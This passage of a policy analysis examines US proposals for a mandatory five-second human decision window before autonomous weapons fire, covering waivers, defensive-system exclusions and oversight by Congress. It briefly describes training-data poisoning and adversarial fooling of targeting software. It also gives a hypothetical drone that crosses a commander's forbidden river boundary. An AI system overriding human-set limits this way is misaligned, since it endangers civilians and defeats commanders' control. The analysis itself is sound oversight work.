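A theatre commander should be able to waive the five-second minimum in advance for one named operation, and a crew in an emergency should be able to fire early and report it afterwards. Only the Secretary of Defense should be able to let a weapon attack without any human approval, because that is a much bigger step. ARI's proposal has a single waiver for all of these cases and doesn't specify most of its terms.

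### The choices in a waiver clause

Congress would have to settle eight things, and it could settle each of them loosely or tightly.

| Choice | Loose version | Tight version |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the authority | Any unit commander | The theatre commander |
| Trigger | The mission makes it necessary | A five-second wait would make a specified task fail |
| Scope | Every unit in the theatre | Six drones in one valley |
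| Duration | Several months | One night |
| Written reasons | A tick on a form | The commander's own account of why waiting would fail |
| Notice to Congress | A yearly total | Within 48 hours |
| Later review | None | An inspector compares the reasons with the firing records |
| Expiry | Somebody has to cancel the waiver | The waiver ends by itself |

Americans for Responsible Innovation specifies only that waivers require mission necessity and that Congress must be notified. Its term "operational commanders" could cover about a dozen officers or several hundred. Limiting waivers to a few senior officers would make oversight easier, but those officers would know less about each operation and might be hard to reach.

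Rank is also easy to define badly. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would require a "designated commander" to exercise ultimate control over the use of force, and defines that person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Taken literally, that definition could mean a four-star officer thousands of kilometres away who knows nothing about the target.

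A waiver clause also has to specify whether a commander can waive only the minimum time or human approval as well; ARI's text would allow either. If the commander waives only the time, an operator still approves each attack but may do so after one second. If the commander also waives approval, the weapon can attack targets that nobody has looked at.

### The Pentagon's waiver

Directive 3000.09 gives the waiver to a much more senior official. The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, may waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for "urgent military need". The request must come from the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs or one of the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews, so a commander in the field cannot apply directly. The directive does not define urgent need, and its waiver clause requires neither written reasons nor an end date.

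This waiver lets officials skip an examination of the weapon that would otherwise happen long before anyone fires it, so they have time to consult Washington. The weapon must still meet the directive's other standards. ARI's waiver would remove a check in the seconds before an attack, when nobody can consult Washington.

The directive's waiver has become broader. Under the 2012 version, the Deputy Secretary could not waive the legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2023 clause has no such exception and covers the whole section on senior review, including the step at which officials confirm that the legal review is complete. Another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so a weapon with a waiver should get a legal review, but senior officials need not confirm that it is complete.

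Little is known about how often the Deputy Secretary has used this power. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, either no programme had met the conditions for a review or those that did had received waivers. When campaigners asked about the process in January 2023, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

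Congress has since required a yearly report, under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that lists each lethal autonomous weapon with a waiver and the date of the waiver. The first report was due by the end of 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The following year's act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of every waiver under the directive. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws).

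The 2026 act also required the yearly reports to include waived legal reviews, perhaps because lawmakers noticed the missing exception. The committees should therefore know about any recent waiver, but the department does not appear to have published a list of waivers.

Thirty days is a long time to wait for notice, because a three-week waiver could begin and end before Congress heard of it. Congress also gets this notice only while the directive requires a review. If the update that the White House has ordered exempted more weapons from review, their makers would need no waiver and Congress would receive no waiver notices for them. Lawmakers would still learn of the update, because a 2023 law requires notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department could not remove a statutory minimum by changing the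 directive.

### Notices about secret operations

The nuclear, cyber and covert-action notices that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes as models are less alike than its paper suggests. For nuclear posture, ARI cites a congressional briefing about an advisory commission, which is a weak precedent for notifying Congress of individual decisions. For cyber operations, it cites section 394 of title 10 of the US Code, but the 48-hour notice is in section 395.

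Section 130f of the same title requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing of any sensitive military operation within 48 hours after it. Such operations include raids to kill or capture particular people outside declared theatres of active armed conflict. Section 395 sets the same deadline for sensitive cyber operations. Neither section requires Congress's permission, but both show that the Pentagon can be expected to report a secret operation within two days. A waiver is a much shorter document, so reporting one should not take 30 days.

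Covert action, in which the government means to hide its role, has stricter rules. Under section 3093 of title 50, the president must personally determine, in a written "finding", that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write a finding first, the decision must be recorded when the president makes it and turned into a finding within 48 hours. The president normally reports the finding to the intelligence committees before the action starts. In extraordinary circumstances he may report only to eight congressional leaders. If he gives no advance notice, he must explain why later.

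A presidential finding, which authorizes covert action, cannot approve an action that has already happened. Congress added this rule in 1991, after the Iran-Contra affair, in which President Reagan had signed a finding to retroactively approve an arms shipment to Iran. A waiver clause needs the same rule. Without it, a commander whose drones had hit a bus could sign a waiver the next morning and make it effective from the day before.

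Commanders should decide whether to waive the minimum, and Congress should be notified within 48 hours afterwards. Copying the whole covert-action procedure would move the decision to the president, and requiring advance notice to Congress would invite the constitutional objection that the president raised to parts of last year's defence act.

### Emergency arms sales

The Arms Export Control Act has an emergency clause that leaves a public record when used but does not define an emergency. Before the US government makes a large arms sale to another country, it must notify Congress, which usually has 30 days to try to block the sale, or 15 for NATO members and a few other allies. The president can skip this wait by certifying, with a detailed justification, that "an emergency exists" which requires the sale in the interests of national security.

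Secretaries of state from both parties used the clause on at least five occasions between 2019 and 2025. In May 2019, Mike Pompeo used it for 22 transfers worth about $8 billion to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, citing threats from Iran. In April 2022, Antony Blinken used it for ammunition for Ukraine, and in December 2023 he used it twice for tank and artillery ammunition for Israel. In early 2025, Marco Rubio used it to speed up about $4 billion in arms for Israel.

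Congress passed resolutions against the 2019 sales, but President Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The State Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Pompeo had followed the procedure in the act, but the office did not judge whether there had been an emergency. It also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk that the weapons would kill civilians.

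The waiver has remained an exception, with five uses in about six years, while the government notifies Congress of dozens of large sales every year. But each time, a cabinet member invoked it publicly and the news covered it, which probably discouraged casual use. A battalion commander who signed a classified waiver would face no such publicity. The 2019 case also shows how little Congress can do once it has received a notice, because it needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

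### Reactors, aircraft and home loans

Some civilian rules let people on the spot break a safety limit immediately. Section 50.54(x) of the US nuclear regulations lets a nuclear plant's staff depart from the technical limits in its licence in an emergency if they have to act immediately to protect the public and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is "immediately apparent". Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. The licence holder must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour and normally send a written report within 60 days.

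Since a senior operator is usually in the control room, getting approval takes only a few words. The rule could apply to a ship or a drone unit with little change. An operator who wanted to fire early would need the agreement of the officer in charge, and both would have to see no other way, such as moving out of the threat's path, to avert it in time.

In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, section 91.3 of the aviation regulations lets the pilot in command break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot has to send a written report only if the FAA asks for one. Pilots have a good reason not to abuse this power, because a bad decision could kill them and everyone else on board, whereas a drone operator may be nowhere near the people at risk. Also, if operators only had to report on request when they fired before the minimum window ended,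 Congress would have no reliable count of those shots.

American consumer credit rules address a different danger, that people will sign away a waiting period without thinking. For many loans secured on a home, the borrower has three business days to cancel, and the lender must generally hold back the money until they have passed. A borrower with a genuine personal financial emergency, such as a foreclosure sale the next day, can waive the wait, but must write, date and sign a statement describing the emergency. With narrow exceptions, lenders may not use printed forms, so they cannot slip a ready-made waiver into the loan papers.

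A military headquarters could produce a waiver template with "mission necessity" already typed in. A ban on templates would force the commander to explain why five seconds matter in this operation. But software can now write a convincing reason in a moment, so a reviewer would have to check the facts as well as the wording.

A borrower who waives a protection gives up something meant for their own benefit. When a commander waives the five-second minimum, the people who lose protection may be civilians or friendly pilots, who have no say in the decision. Someone outside the commander's unit should therefore review the waiver.

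| Rule | Who decides | Trigger | Who is told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI's waiver | Operational commanders | Mission necessity | Congress, with no deadline |
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | Defence committees, within 30 days |
| Sensitive military and cyber operations | No waiver involved | The operation itself | Defence committees, within 48 hours |
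| Covert action | The president | Foreign policy objectives and national security | Intelligence committees, normally beforehand |
| Emergency arms sales | The president, in practice the secretary of state | An undefined emergency | Congress, when certifying the emergency |
| Departure from a reactor licence | A licensed senior operator | Immediate danger, with no equally good permitted action apparent | Nuclear regulator, within an hour |
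| Departure from flight rules | The pilot in command | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | FAA, if it asks |
| Waiver of a home-loan waiting period | The borrower | A personal financial emergency | The lender, before paying out |

Reactor operators and pilots can act at once, but only for a narrow reason. The president and the Deputy Secretary can act for broader reasons, but they are few and easier for Congress to watch. ARI would let a potentially large number of officers act for a broad reason, which is the least protective combination.

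A law without a waiver clause can still let noncompliant systems stay in use indefinitely. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill has no such clause, and the Secretary would have to stop using any existing system that he could not certify as compliant. But the bill also lets him submit a justification for "continued use" while engineers fix the system. A Secretary who wanted to keep the weapon in service would probably treat this as permission, and it would have no time limit.

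### A raid with communications cut

Suppose 40 soldiers land at night in an enemy valley to destroy two missile launchers. They bring six armed drones, whose software recommends targets to operators travelling with the team. Twenty minutes after the landing, the enemy jams the team's link to headquarters for two hours.

If the operators can still control the drones, the five-second minimum rarely stops them from acting in time, because a launcher takes minutes to prepare or drive off. A truck racing towards the soldiers at 60 kilometres an hour is a harder case. If a drone spots the truck 150 metres from the soldiers, it will reach them in nine seconds, which leaves the operator four seconds after the minimum. At 80 metres, the truck will reach them before the five seconds are over. The soldiers could fire their rifles straight away, but rifles may not stop a truck.

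With an advance waiver, the theatre commander would sign a document that afternoon. It might let the operators of these six drones approve attacks on military vehicles without waiting, in this valley, between midnight and 4 a.m. The waiver still works when headquarters is out of reach, but the commander signs it before knowing what the team will meet. If a bus full of fleeing families enters the valley at 1.30 a.m., headquarters may see it on a satellite image and want to withdraw the waiver, but has no way to tell the team. The waiver should therefore require the team to go back to waiting if it sees civilians.

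If the captain leading the raid holds the power instead, he can take the bus into account. But he cannot usefully waive a five-second wait for a single shot, because asking him and getting an answer could take about as long. He would have to grant the waiver before the truck appeared, and a cautious captain might do so as soon as his helicopter landed. A more junior officer, who badly wants his soldiers to get home, would then be granting the waiver in advance.

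On-the-spot waivers are also weak because a captain who wrongly believes the ship is under attack would probably waive the minimum. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were both convinced that they faced an attack, and both were wrong. If the minimum stayed in force, an operator facing the raid could at least use the five seconds to question the captain's belief.

Under a rule modelled on the one for nuclear plants, nobody would need a waiver before the raid. The operator would see the truck at 80 metres, get the captain's verbal agreement and use the console's emergency override. The system would record the early shot, and the captain would report it once the link was back. The 48-hour reporting deadline should run from when the link returns, because otherwise the team could miss it through no fault of its own.

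| | Headquarters out of reach | Drones out of reach too | Civilians arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance waiver from the theatre commander | Works | Works only if it also waives human approval | Nobody outside the valley can withdraw it |
| Waiver from the captain on the spot | Works if he grants it early enough | He cannot send it to the drones | He can cancel it |
| Fire early and report afterwards | Works | No operator can fire | Each early shot needs its own reason |

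If jamming also cuts the link between the operators and the drones, the operators can't approve targets, so the drones can go on attacking new ones only if someone has waived human approval as well as the five-second minimum. Schiff's bill would forbid this by limiting an uncrewed weapon that lost its link to targets an operator had already selected.

Under that restriction, operators could still examine each launcher for the full five seconds before the jamming starts and approve both attacks. A drone that then lost its link could finish an approved attack within, say, ten minutes, without a waiver. Civilians could walk up to a launcher after its attack is approved, so the approval should expire quickly and should lapse if the drone's sensors detect people nearby.

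In the raid, therefore, the crew should be able to depart from the minimum in an emergency, and the theatre commander should be able to waive it in advance for operations in which fast attacks are likely. Letting the captain waive it as well would add little. Permission for drones to find and attack new targets by themselves should come from the Secretary, who can ask whether testing has shown that the software can distinguish a launcher from a bus.

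### When the waiver becomes the rule

A waiver can comply with the law and still effectively eliminate the minimum. Suppose a theatre commander waives the minimum for every drone unit in the region for 90 days because of the pace of operations, then renews the waiver each quarter. Congress would receive four accurate notices a year. If the units carried out 500 engagements a month, 6,000 engagements a year would have no guaranteed decision window.

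Commanders may well feel pressure to do this. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that in April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. The doctrine warns that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". For a force that trained to fight this way, the five-second minimum would be a daily obstacle, and a standing waiver would be the easiest solution.

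A fixed end date isn't enough to keep a waiver temporary if renewal is easy. Under the National Emergencies Act, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

Congress could limit each waiver of the minimum to one operation and 72 hours, which would easily cover the raid. But a commander could then cover a whole year by signing about 120 waivers in a row, so the statute would also need a cap on the total, for example ten days in any 90 for the same unit. Only the Secretary could extend a waiver beyond that cap. A long campaign might warrant several extensions, but the Secretary would have to justify each one with new facts.

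The weapon itself can enforce the waiver's end time. Headquarters could load the drones' consoles with a code that removes the five-second lock until 4 a.m. and then expires, even if the team is still cut off. If the helicopters are late and the soldiers are still in the valley at 5 a.m., the five-second wait applies again, but the operators can still use the emergency override.

Notices to Congress should give the number of engagements as well as waivers, and the firing records would show whether a waiver had been necessary. If a unit carried out 200 engagements under a waiver and fired within five seconds in only three of them, it could have managed with the emergency override. The Pentagon's inspector general, who is outside the commander's chain of command, could compare a sample of these records with the written reasons. The inspector should also look at units that use the override often,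 since firing early and reporting afterwards could also become routine.

Finally, Congress could set the waiver power to expire after three years unless it passes a new law. Lawmakers who want to block an arms sale need a majority large enough to override a veto. With an expiration date, the Pentagon would have to persuade Congress to renew the waiver power, and lawmakers could refuse by doing nothing.

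## Should time-critical defensive systems be excluded?

Yes, but Congress should exempt particular shots instead of whole weapons. A gun's crew may have no time to decide about one target and several minutes to decide about another. The law should let a weapon skip the five-second wait only when it is defending something nearby, its target is a munition or an uncrewed craft, and a person would have less than five seconds to decide. People would still set limits on the weapon beforehand and examine its mistakes afterwards.

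### The case for excluding them

A law requiring a five-second wait would make some defensive weapons useless. The Trophy system, for example, has a fraction of a second to stop a grenade fired from close by. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants to exclude defensive systems where "any latency is incompatible operationally".

A vaguer rule might not need an exclusion. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would essentially ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Pentagon could argue that the appropriate level for Trophy is a decision to switch it on, but it could not make that argument under a mandatory five-second decision window.

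Waivers would be a poor substitute for an exclusion. Every vehicle with Trophy would need one on every day of a deployment, so commanders would sign them routinely and Congress would struggle to spot the unusual ones. If Trophy were excluded, waivers could be kept for operations in which a commander has a choice.

Defensive systems also usually target projectiles. If Trophy fires at a grenade that would have missed, it wastes a countermeasure and may injure someone standing nearby, whereas a drone that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher kills the passengers. In Small Wars Journal, Eric Wesley, a retired Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, would require the most direct human review for weapons that select people or operate in populated areas. They regard a ship's defence against missiles as a different moral case.

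ARI notes that Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have also had autonomous functions for decades, which gave militaries time to train crews and find faults. But Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Long service is therefore a better argument for excluding these weapons' shots at projectiles than for excluding all their shots.

Several lawmakers who want tighter control of military AI accept that some defensive weapons need different treatment. Representative Tom Barrett, a sponsor of the House bill, said that AI "should never be the one making life-or-death decisions", according to the Office of Congressman Tom Barrett (2026). Yet Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that his bill would exempt missile defence. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), states that it does not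 prohibit autonomous weapons "designed to intercept incoming threats" as long as their design includes human supervision. Senator Schiff's bill also has an exception for "time-critical defensive systems".

Wesley and Poynton argue that once Congress accepts that some threats are too fast for a person to approve each shot, it has to ask which other missions could run within limits that a commander sets in advance. Their example is a weapon that attacks enemy armoured vehicles in a defined area for an hour. But a commander hunting tanks can often arrange for someone to approve each attack, which nobody could do in time to stop a grenade. Congress can more easily resist extending the exclusion to other missions if it covers only shots that nobody has time to approve.

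### The case for keeping the exclusion narrow

"Defensive" describes why someone fires, but the same launcher can hit a missile or an airliner. The crew of the cruiser that shot down Iran Air 655 were trying to defend their ship. Armies can also stretch the word to cover attacks. A commander might describe an attack on a rocket depot as defence of the base that the rockets would have hit.

An exclusion for missiles also depends on a person or system identifying the missile correctly. Measured speed helps distinguish anti-ship missiles from boats and helicopters, which are too slow to be missiles, but it is less useful for ruling out jets, because many cruise missiles fly about as fast as an airliner.

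Machine learning makes these errors harder to predict. If a contractor replaces an older weapon's fixed rules with a trained model, the weapon keeps its name but may fail in new ways. ARI warns that an enemy could corrupt the training data so that the model mistakes a type of civilian vehicle for a military one. An enemy could also alter an object slightly to fool the software. Researchers have used tape to make an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If targets classified as missiles were exempt from human review, an enemy would have a reason to make friendly aircraft look like missiles.

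Defenders of learned software reply that it may identify targets better than people do. Wesley and Poynton cite John Murray, another retired general, who recalled that the Army could consider a tank gunner ready for battle once he correctly identified 80 percent of vehicles on flash cards as friend or foe. Experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 percent on recognition tasks. An air-defence system with that accuracy could still be dangerous near an airport. If 1,000 harmless aircraft flew past for every missile, the system would wrongly flag about 12 of them.

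Exemptions also tend to widen. The Pentagon's exemption grew in 2023 to include networked weapons and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. ARI cites a 2021 study by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who argue that decades of automated air defence have made a smaller human role in the use of force seem normal. A contractor who wants to avoid the five-second wait has a reason to call a new weapon defensive, though it is hard to prove that one exemption leads to the next.

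Campaigners worry most about weapons that attack people. Human Rights Watch (2025) called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and said many states and the Red Cross also wanted one. Such a ban would cover a sentry gun that fires at anyone approaching a base, even though its purpose is defensive, but not a gun that fires only at shells.

### Five ways to draft the exclusion

Congress could define the exclusion by the weapon's name, its function, its target, the time available or a combination of these.

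| Draft | What may fire without the five-second wait | Closest existing text |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | Trophy, Iron Fist, C-RAM and Phalanx | ARI's examples, which do not include Phalanx |
| Function | Any weapon defending a nearby base, ship, vehicle or aircraft against attack | Kelly's bill |
| Target | Any weapon firing at a munition in flight or an uncrewed craft | The House bill, which adds "other weapons" |
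| Time | Any weapon whose crew would have less than five seconds to decide | ARI's wording about latency |
| Combination | A weapon defending something nearby against an approaching munition or uncrewed craft, when its crew would have less than five seconds | Schiff's bill |

Every row is only a loose match. The Pentagon's directive tests for function, target and time together, but it exempts weapons only from senior review. These drafts would remove the human decision window.

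Six hard cases show how the drafts differ:

- Someone fires a grenade at a vehicle with an active protection system while infantry are standing beside it.
- A ship's Phalanx gun tracks an aircraft that nobody has identified.
- A new counter-drone gun guards a military base beside an airport.
- Rockets hit a base, and an armed drone finds the launcher that fired them.
- An interceptor in orbit could attack a rocket that is still climbing.
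- An armed drone comes under attack and can fire back.

In the table, "excluded" means that the weapon may fire without waiting, and "waits" means that the five-second minimum applies.

| Case | Named list | Function | Target | Time | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active protection near infantry | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ship's gun and unidentified aircraft | Excluded | Excluded if the crew thinks it is attacking | Waits, unless someone labels it a missile | Waits if detected early | Waits, unless labelled a missile and very close |
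| Counter-drone gun near an airport | Waits until Congress lists it | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded only at short range | Excluded only at short range |
| Strike on the launcher | Waits | Unclear | Waits if it has a crew | Excluded if it is about to fire again | Waits |
| Boost-phase interceptor | Waits until Congress lists it | Waits | Excluded | Depends on how many interceptors there are | Waits |
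| Armed drone defending itself | Waits | Excluded | Excluded against missiles and drones, waits against people | Excluded if the attacker is close | Excluded only against close missiles and drones |

### The errors each draft makes

An exclusion that lists weapons by name is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can check whether a weapon is on the list. Congress would also have to debate each addition publicly. But the list would let Phalanx fire at an unidentified aircraft without waiting, even if the crew had a minute to look at it. Congress would have to pass another law before a new counter-drone gun could be excluded. A listed weapon would also stay excluded after a software update changed how it chose targets.

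A function test avoids the delay for new weapons. But like an exemption for self-defence, it is flawed because it depends on the crew's belief that they are under attack. A commander could also argue that hitting the rocket launcher protects the base from the next salvo. Without a limit on targets, even the sentry gun would pass, because shooting people who approach a base is local defence. Kelly's bill has this weakness because it does not define an "incoming threat", so a truck driving towards the gate might count as one.

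A test based on the target works well for the sentry gun and the armed drone, which would have to wait before firing at people. But it would excuse the airport crew from checking a drone a kilometre away, even though they might have 30 seconds to do so and the drone might belong to the airport's own inspectors. It would also exclude the boost-phase interceptor, although a human check is physically possible there and mistakenly firing at a satellite launch could start a crisis.

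A time test comes closest to ARI's reasoning that physics sets the limit. Its main flaw is that it could also exempt attacks, which can be urgent too. A targeted launcher may be about to fire again or drive under a bridge, and soldiers shooting at an armed drone may be seconds from hitting it. If time were the only test, the drone could fire at those soldiers without anyone's approval.

Crews and designers can also create the shortage of time themselves. If an officer watches an unidentified aircraft for two minutes and hesitates until four seconds remain, a badly worded time test would excuse her from the five-second wait. The statute should measure the time from when the crew first had enough data to decide and count it once for each target. The boost-phase interceptors pose the same problem on a larger scale, because a government that bought too few would leave no time for a human decision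 and so qualify for the exclusion.

Combining the three tests leads to fewer serious errors because a shot has to pass all of them to skip the wait. The launcher is not approaching the base, so a strike on it has to wait. The boost-phase interceptor is not defending anything nearby, so it has to wait too, unless the Secretary of Defense grants a waiver. A system could fire on the unidentified aircraft without waiting only if someone wrongly labelled the aircraft a missile and it was also very close.

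The combination may also delay a shot that turns out to have been urgent. A crew might be unsure whether an object four seconds away is a missile or a friendly jet. An officer would then have to use the emergency override. That seems better than letting the software decide, but a missile could hit the ship while she decides.

Software would struggle to apply three legal tests in a fraction of a second, so engineers should do most of the work beforehand. Trophy could pass once, during certification, if tests showed that it fires only at projectiles and never leaves a person time to decide. For other weapons, they could turn the time test into a distance for each kind of target. On the earlier figures for a small drone, flying at 20 metres per second with ten seconds lost to processing and the interceptor's flight, the crew has exactly five seconds if they first detect it 500 metres away:

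(500 m − 200 m) ÷ 20 m/s − 10 s = 5 s

The counter-drone gun could then fire without waiting only if its crew first detected the drone within 500 metres. That distance would need to be longer for faster drones.

### The combination in Schiff's bill

Schiff's Senate bill contains the most careful exclusion now before Congress. It applies when a person would not have enough time between detection and interception to authorise each engagement. Death or serious injury to any person must not be a reasonably foreseeable result. The weapon must also either be used only against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles, or fall into a second category, "unmanned aircraft systems".

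The second category is ambiguous. The drafters probably meant weapons that shoot down drones, but the words literally describe drones themselves. The exclusion could then cover an American armed drone that had little time to act. The condition about death and injury would normally prevent the exclusion from covering fire at people, but a clearer phrase such as "defence against incoming unmanned aircraft" would remove the doubt.

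The word "exclusively" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Phalanx never qualifies, because it can also fire at boats and helicopters, or that it qualifies whenever a ship is using it only against missiles. The second reading makes more sense, but Congress should make it explicit.

Congress should not copy the injury condition into a law that sets a minimum wait before firing. In Schiff's bill, a weapon that fails the condition must meet the bill's ordinary design and review rules but can still fire. Under a five-second minimum, it would have to wait. If infantry are standing beside the vehicle, an injury from the countermeasure may be foreseeable, and Trophy would then have to hold fire while the grenade hit. The grenade might kill those soldiers and the crew. The vehicle's commander should decide before an attack when Trophy must hold fire, by putting a protection zone on standby while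 troops get in or out.

Like the Pentagon's directive, Schiff's bill requires no senior review for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms. But the bill withdraws that exemption if the weapon's engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects in cluttered surroundings. A counter-drone gun beside an airport would probably need this review. However, a weapon that qualified as a time-critical defensive system would be exempt from that whole section of the bill, including the rule about populated areas.

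### What should replace the five seconds

Time-critical defensive systems should be exempt only from the mandatory decision window. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill would exempt them from much more, including its limits on area, time and targets, its procedures for shutting a weapon down, and its rule for drones that lose their communications link. These limits matter most when nobody approves each shot. The Pentagon's directive has similar limits on area and time, but the department can rewrite it.

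A named officer should decide when a weapon may fire by itself. This is often the last decision a person can make without hurrying, so it is a good place for the check that the exclusion removes. Before switching Phalanx to automatic mode, the officer could ask which friendly aircraft are due back and whether another ship is in the line of fire. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph in the Geneva draft that calls for oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Recording who switched the weapon on, and why, would make that responsibility easier to trace.

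**Limits on area and duration.** The commander of the base beside the airport could block the gun from firing towards the runway's approach path. The gun would then not fire at an airliner in that area, even if the software mistook it for a drone. But an enemy who discovered the blocked area could send drones through it, so the base might need a jammer or another gun to cover that side. Automatic fire could also be set to end after two hours unless an officer renewed it.

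Nobody can press a stop control fast enough to prevent Trophy's first shot. Such a control is more useful for a gun that fires repeatedly or an interceptor that flies for several seconds. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would require a way to intervene, but only "when appropriate given system design" and as far as practicable, so a contractor could argue that its design leaves no time for intervention. Congress should at least require a control that prevents the next shot.

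The weapon's software should block automatic fire at people and at anything that may have people aboard. The Pentagon's phrase "materiel targets" is too loose because it could include a crewed boat. A minimum target speed could enforce part of the restriction. A gun set to fire automatically only at objects faster than 150 metres per second would never engage a fishing boat, but it could still engage a crewed jet.

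Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon's test office try weapons against jamming, spoofing and other deception before fielding and again after any significant software update. But this certification applies only to weapons that select and engage targets "without human supervision", so it probably wouldn't cover Phalanx and Patriot, which people supervise. The testing section of Schiff's bill is better here because it also applies to excluded weapons. It requires tests with realistic civilian activity and an enemy who adapts, and lets testers check whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation. Congress could make this check compulsory, because it would show whether a weapon needs the exclusion.

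The Pentagon is trying to shorten safety and legal reviews of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memorandum that bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Under the memorandum, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Officials may grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the weapon.

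There are good reasons to exclude these systems, since leaving a base unprotected is also dangerous. The memorandum also leaves the rules on using counter-drone systems unchanged. But if a contractor retrains the software that distinguishes drones from other aircraft, the department should treat that as a material change. Moving a gun from an empty desert to the edge of an airport should count as a new use, because officials might otherwise rely on tests done where there were no airliners.

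Learned software may need a stricter standard. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asks negotiators to restore a passage requiring that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for it. Wesley and Poynton, who support autonomy much more, would still ban systems whose actions nobody can predict, audit or reconstruct. Congress could limit the exclusion to weapons whose current software the test office has certified, so that a weapon would lose the exclusion when an untested version is installed.

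Kelly's bill would create a central repository of incident reports, modelled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. It would include near misses and cases in which a weapon selected a target against the commander's intent, even if it never fired. Such cases matter a great deal for excluded weapons. If a supervisor stops Phalanx from firing at a helicopter, nobody dies and there may be no formal investigation, but the next such mistake could be fatal. Congress would receive a classified briefing on the reports at least twice a year. If a weapon repeatedly selected the wrong targets, Congress could narrow its exclusion before an accident happened.

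## Is a timed window before firing the right safeguard?

A timed window is a sensible backup but a poor main safeguard. It can stop an operator from approving an attack by reflex, but it can't fix badly trained software or a commander's decision to send a weapon to the wrong place. Critics argue that judgment matters more before launch, that enemies will fire faster, that a weapon with jammed communications can't wait for approval, and that crews will simply sit through the countdown. ARI answers most of these objections reasonably well, but its minimum would prevent some useful weapons from firing once jamming cuts them off.

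### Judgment before the launch

In Small Wars Journal, Wesley and Poynton argue that a person can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. In their example of a one-hour mission against armoured vehicles, the commander sets the boundaries, the features that mark a target, the confidence level the software must reach and the conditions for aborting. They doubt that another person adds much by clicking "approve" just before the weapon fires, since that person may have been awake for 18 hours and be under fire. They also note that the law of war protects civilians without requiring a human to fire the weapon.

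Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, reach a similar view from military doctrine. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them decide how. The researchers would treat an autonomous machine as one of these subordinates. They think the more familiar idea of "meaningful human control" assumes that a supervisor can always watch and step in, but that jamming can prevent such supervision and that relying on it gives up much of the machine's speed.

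Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the detour partway through. Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success because the vehicle served the commander's intent.

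An armed drone that behaved in the same way would be alarming. Suppose a commander forbids attacks beyond a river because families live on the far side. If a tank crosses the bridge while the communications link is down, the drone might follow it because the commander wanted the tank destroyed. The software would then have overridden the commander's decision to protect those families. Anyone who relies on decisions made before launch therefore needs limits that the software cannot reinterpret.

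Newer software could make this harder. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents built on large language models, which can break a goal into steps, choose which sensors to consult and change the plan as they go. If a commander tells such an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7", the agent chooses the smaller goals and reorders them when a new aircraft appears. The commander's instruction may then explain very little about why a particular target was hit.

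Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, runs on agents of this kind. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Days later, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

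Wesley and Poynton's commander avoids some of this trouble by setting fixed boundaries and thresholds. But a commander can only decide in advance which kinds of vehicle are lawful targets. Someone still has to judge whether the object on the screen 40 minutes later is one of those vehicles or an ambulance built on the same chassis.

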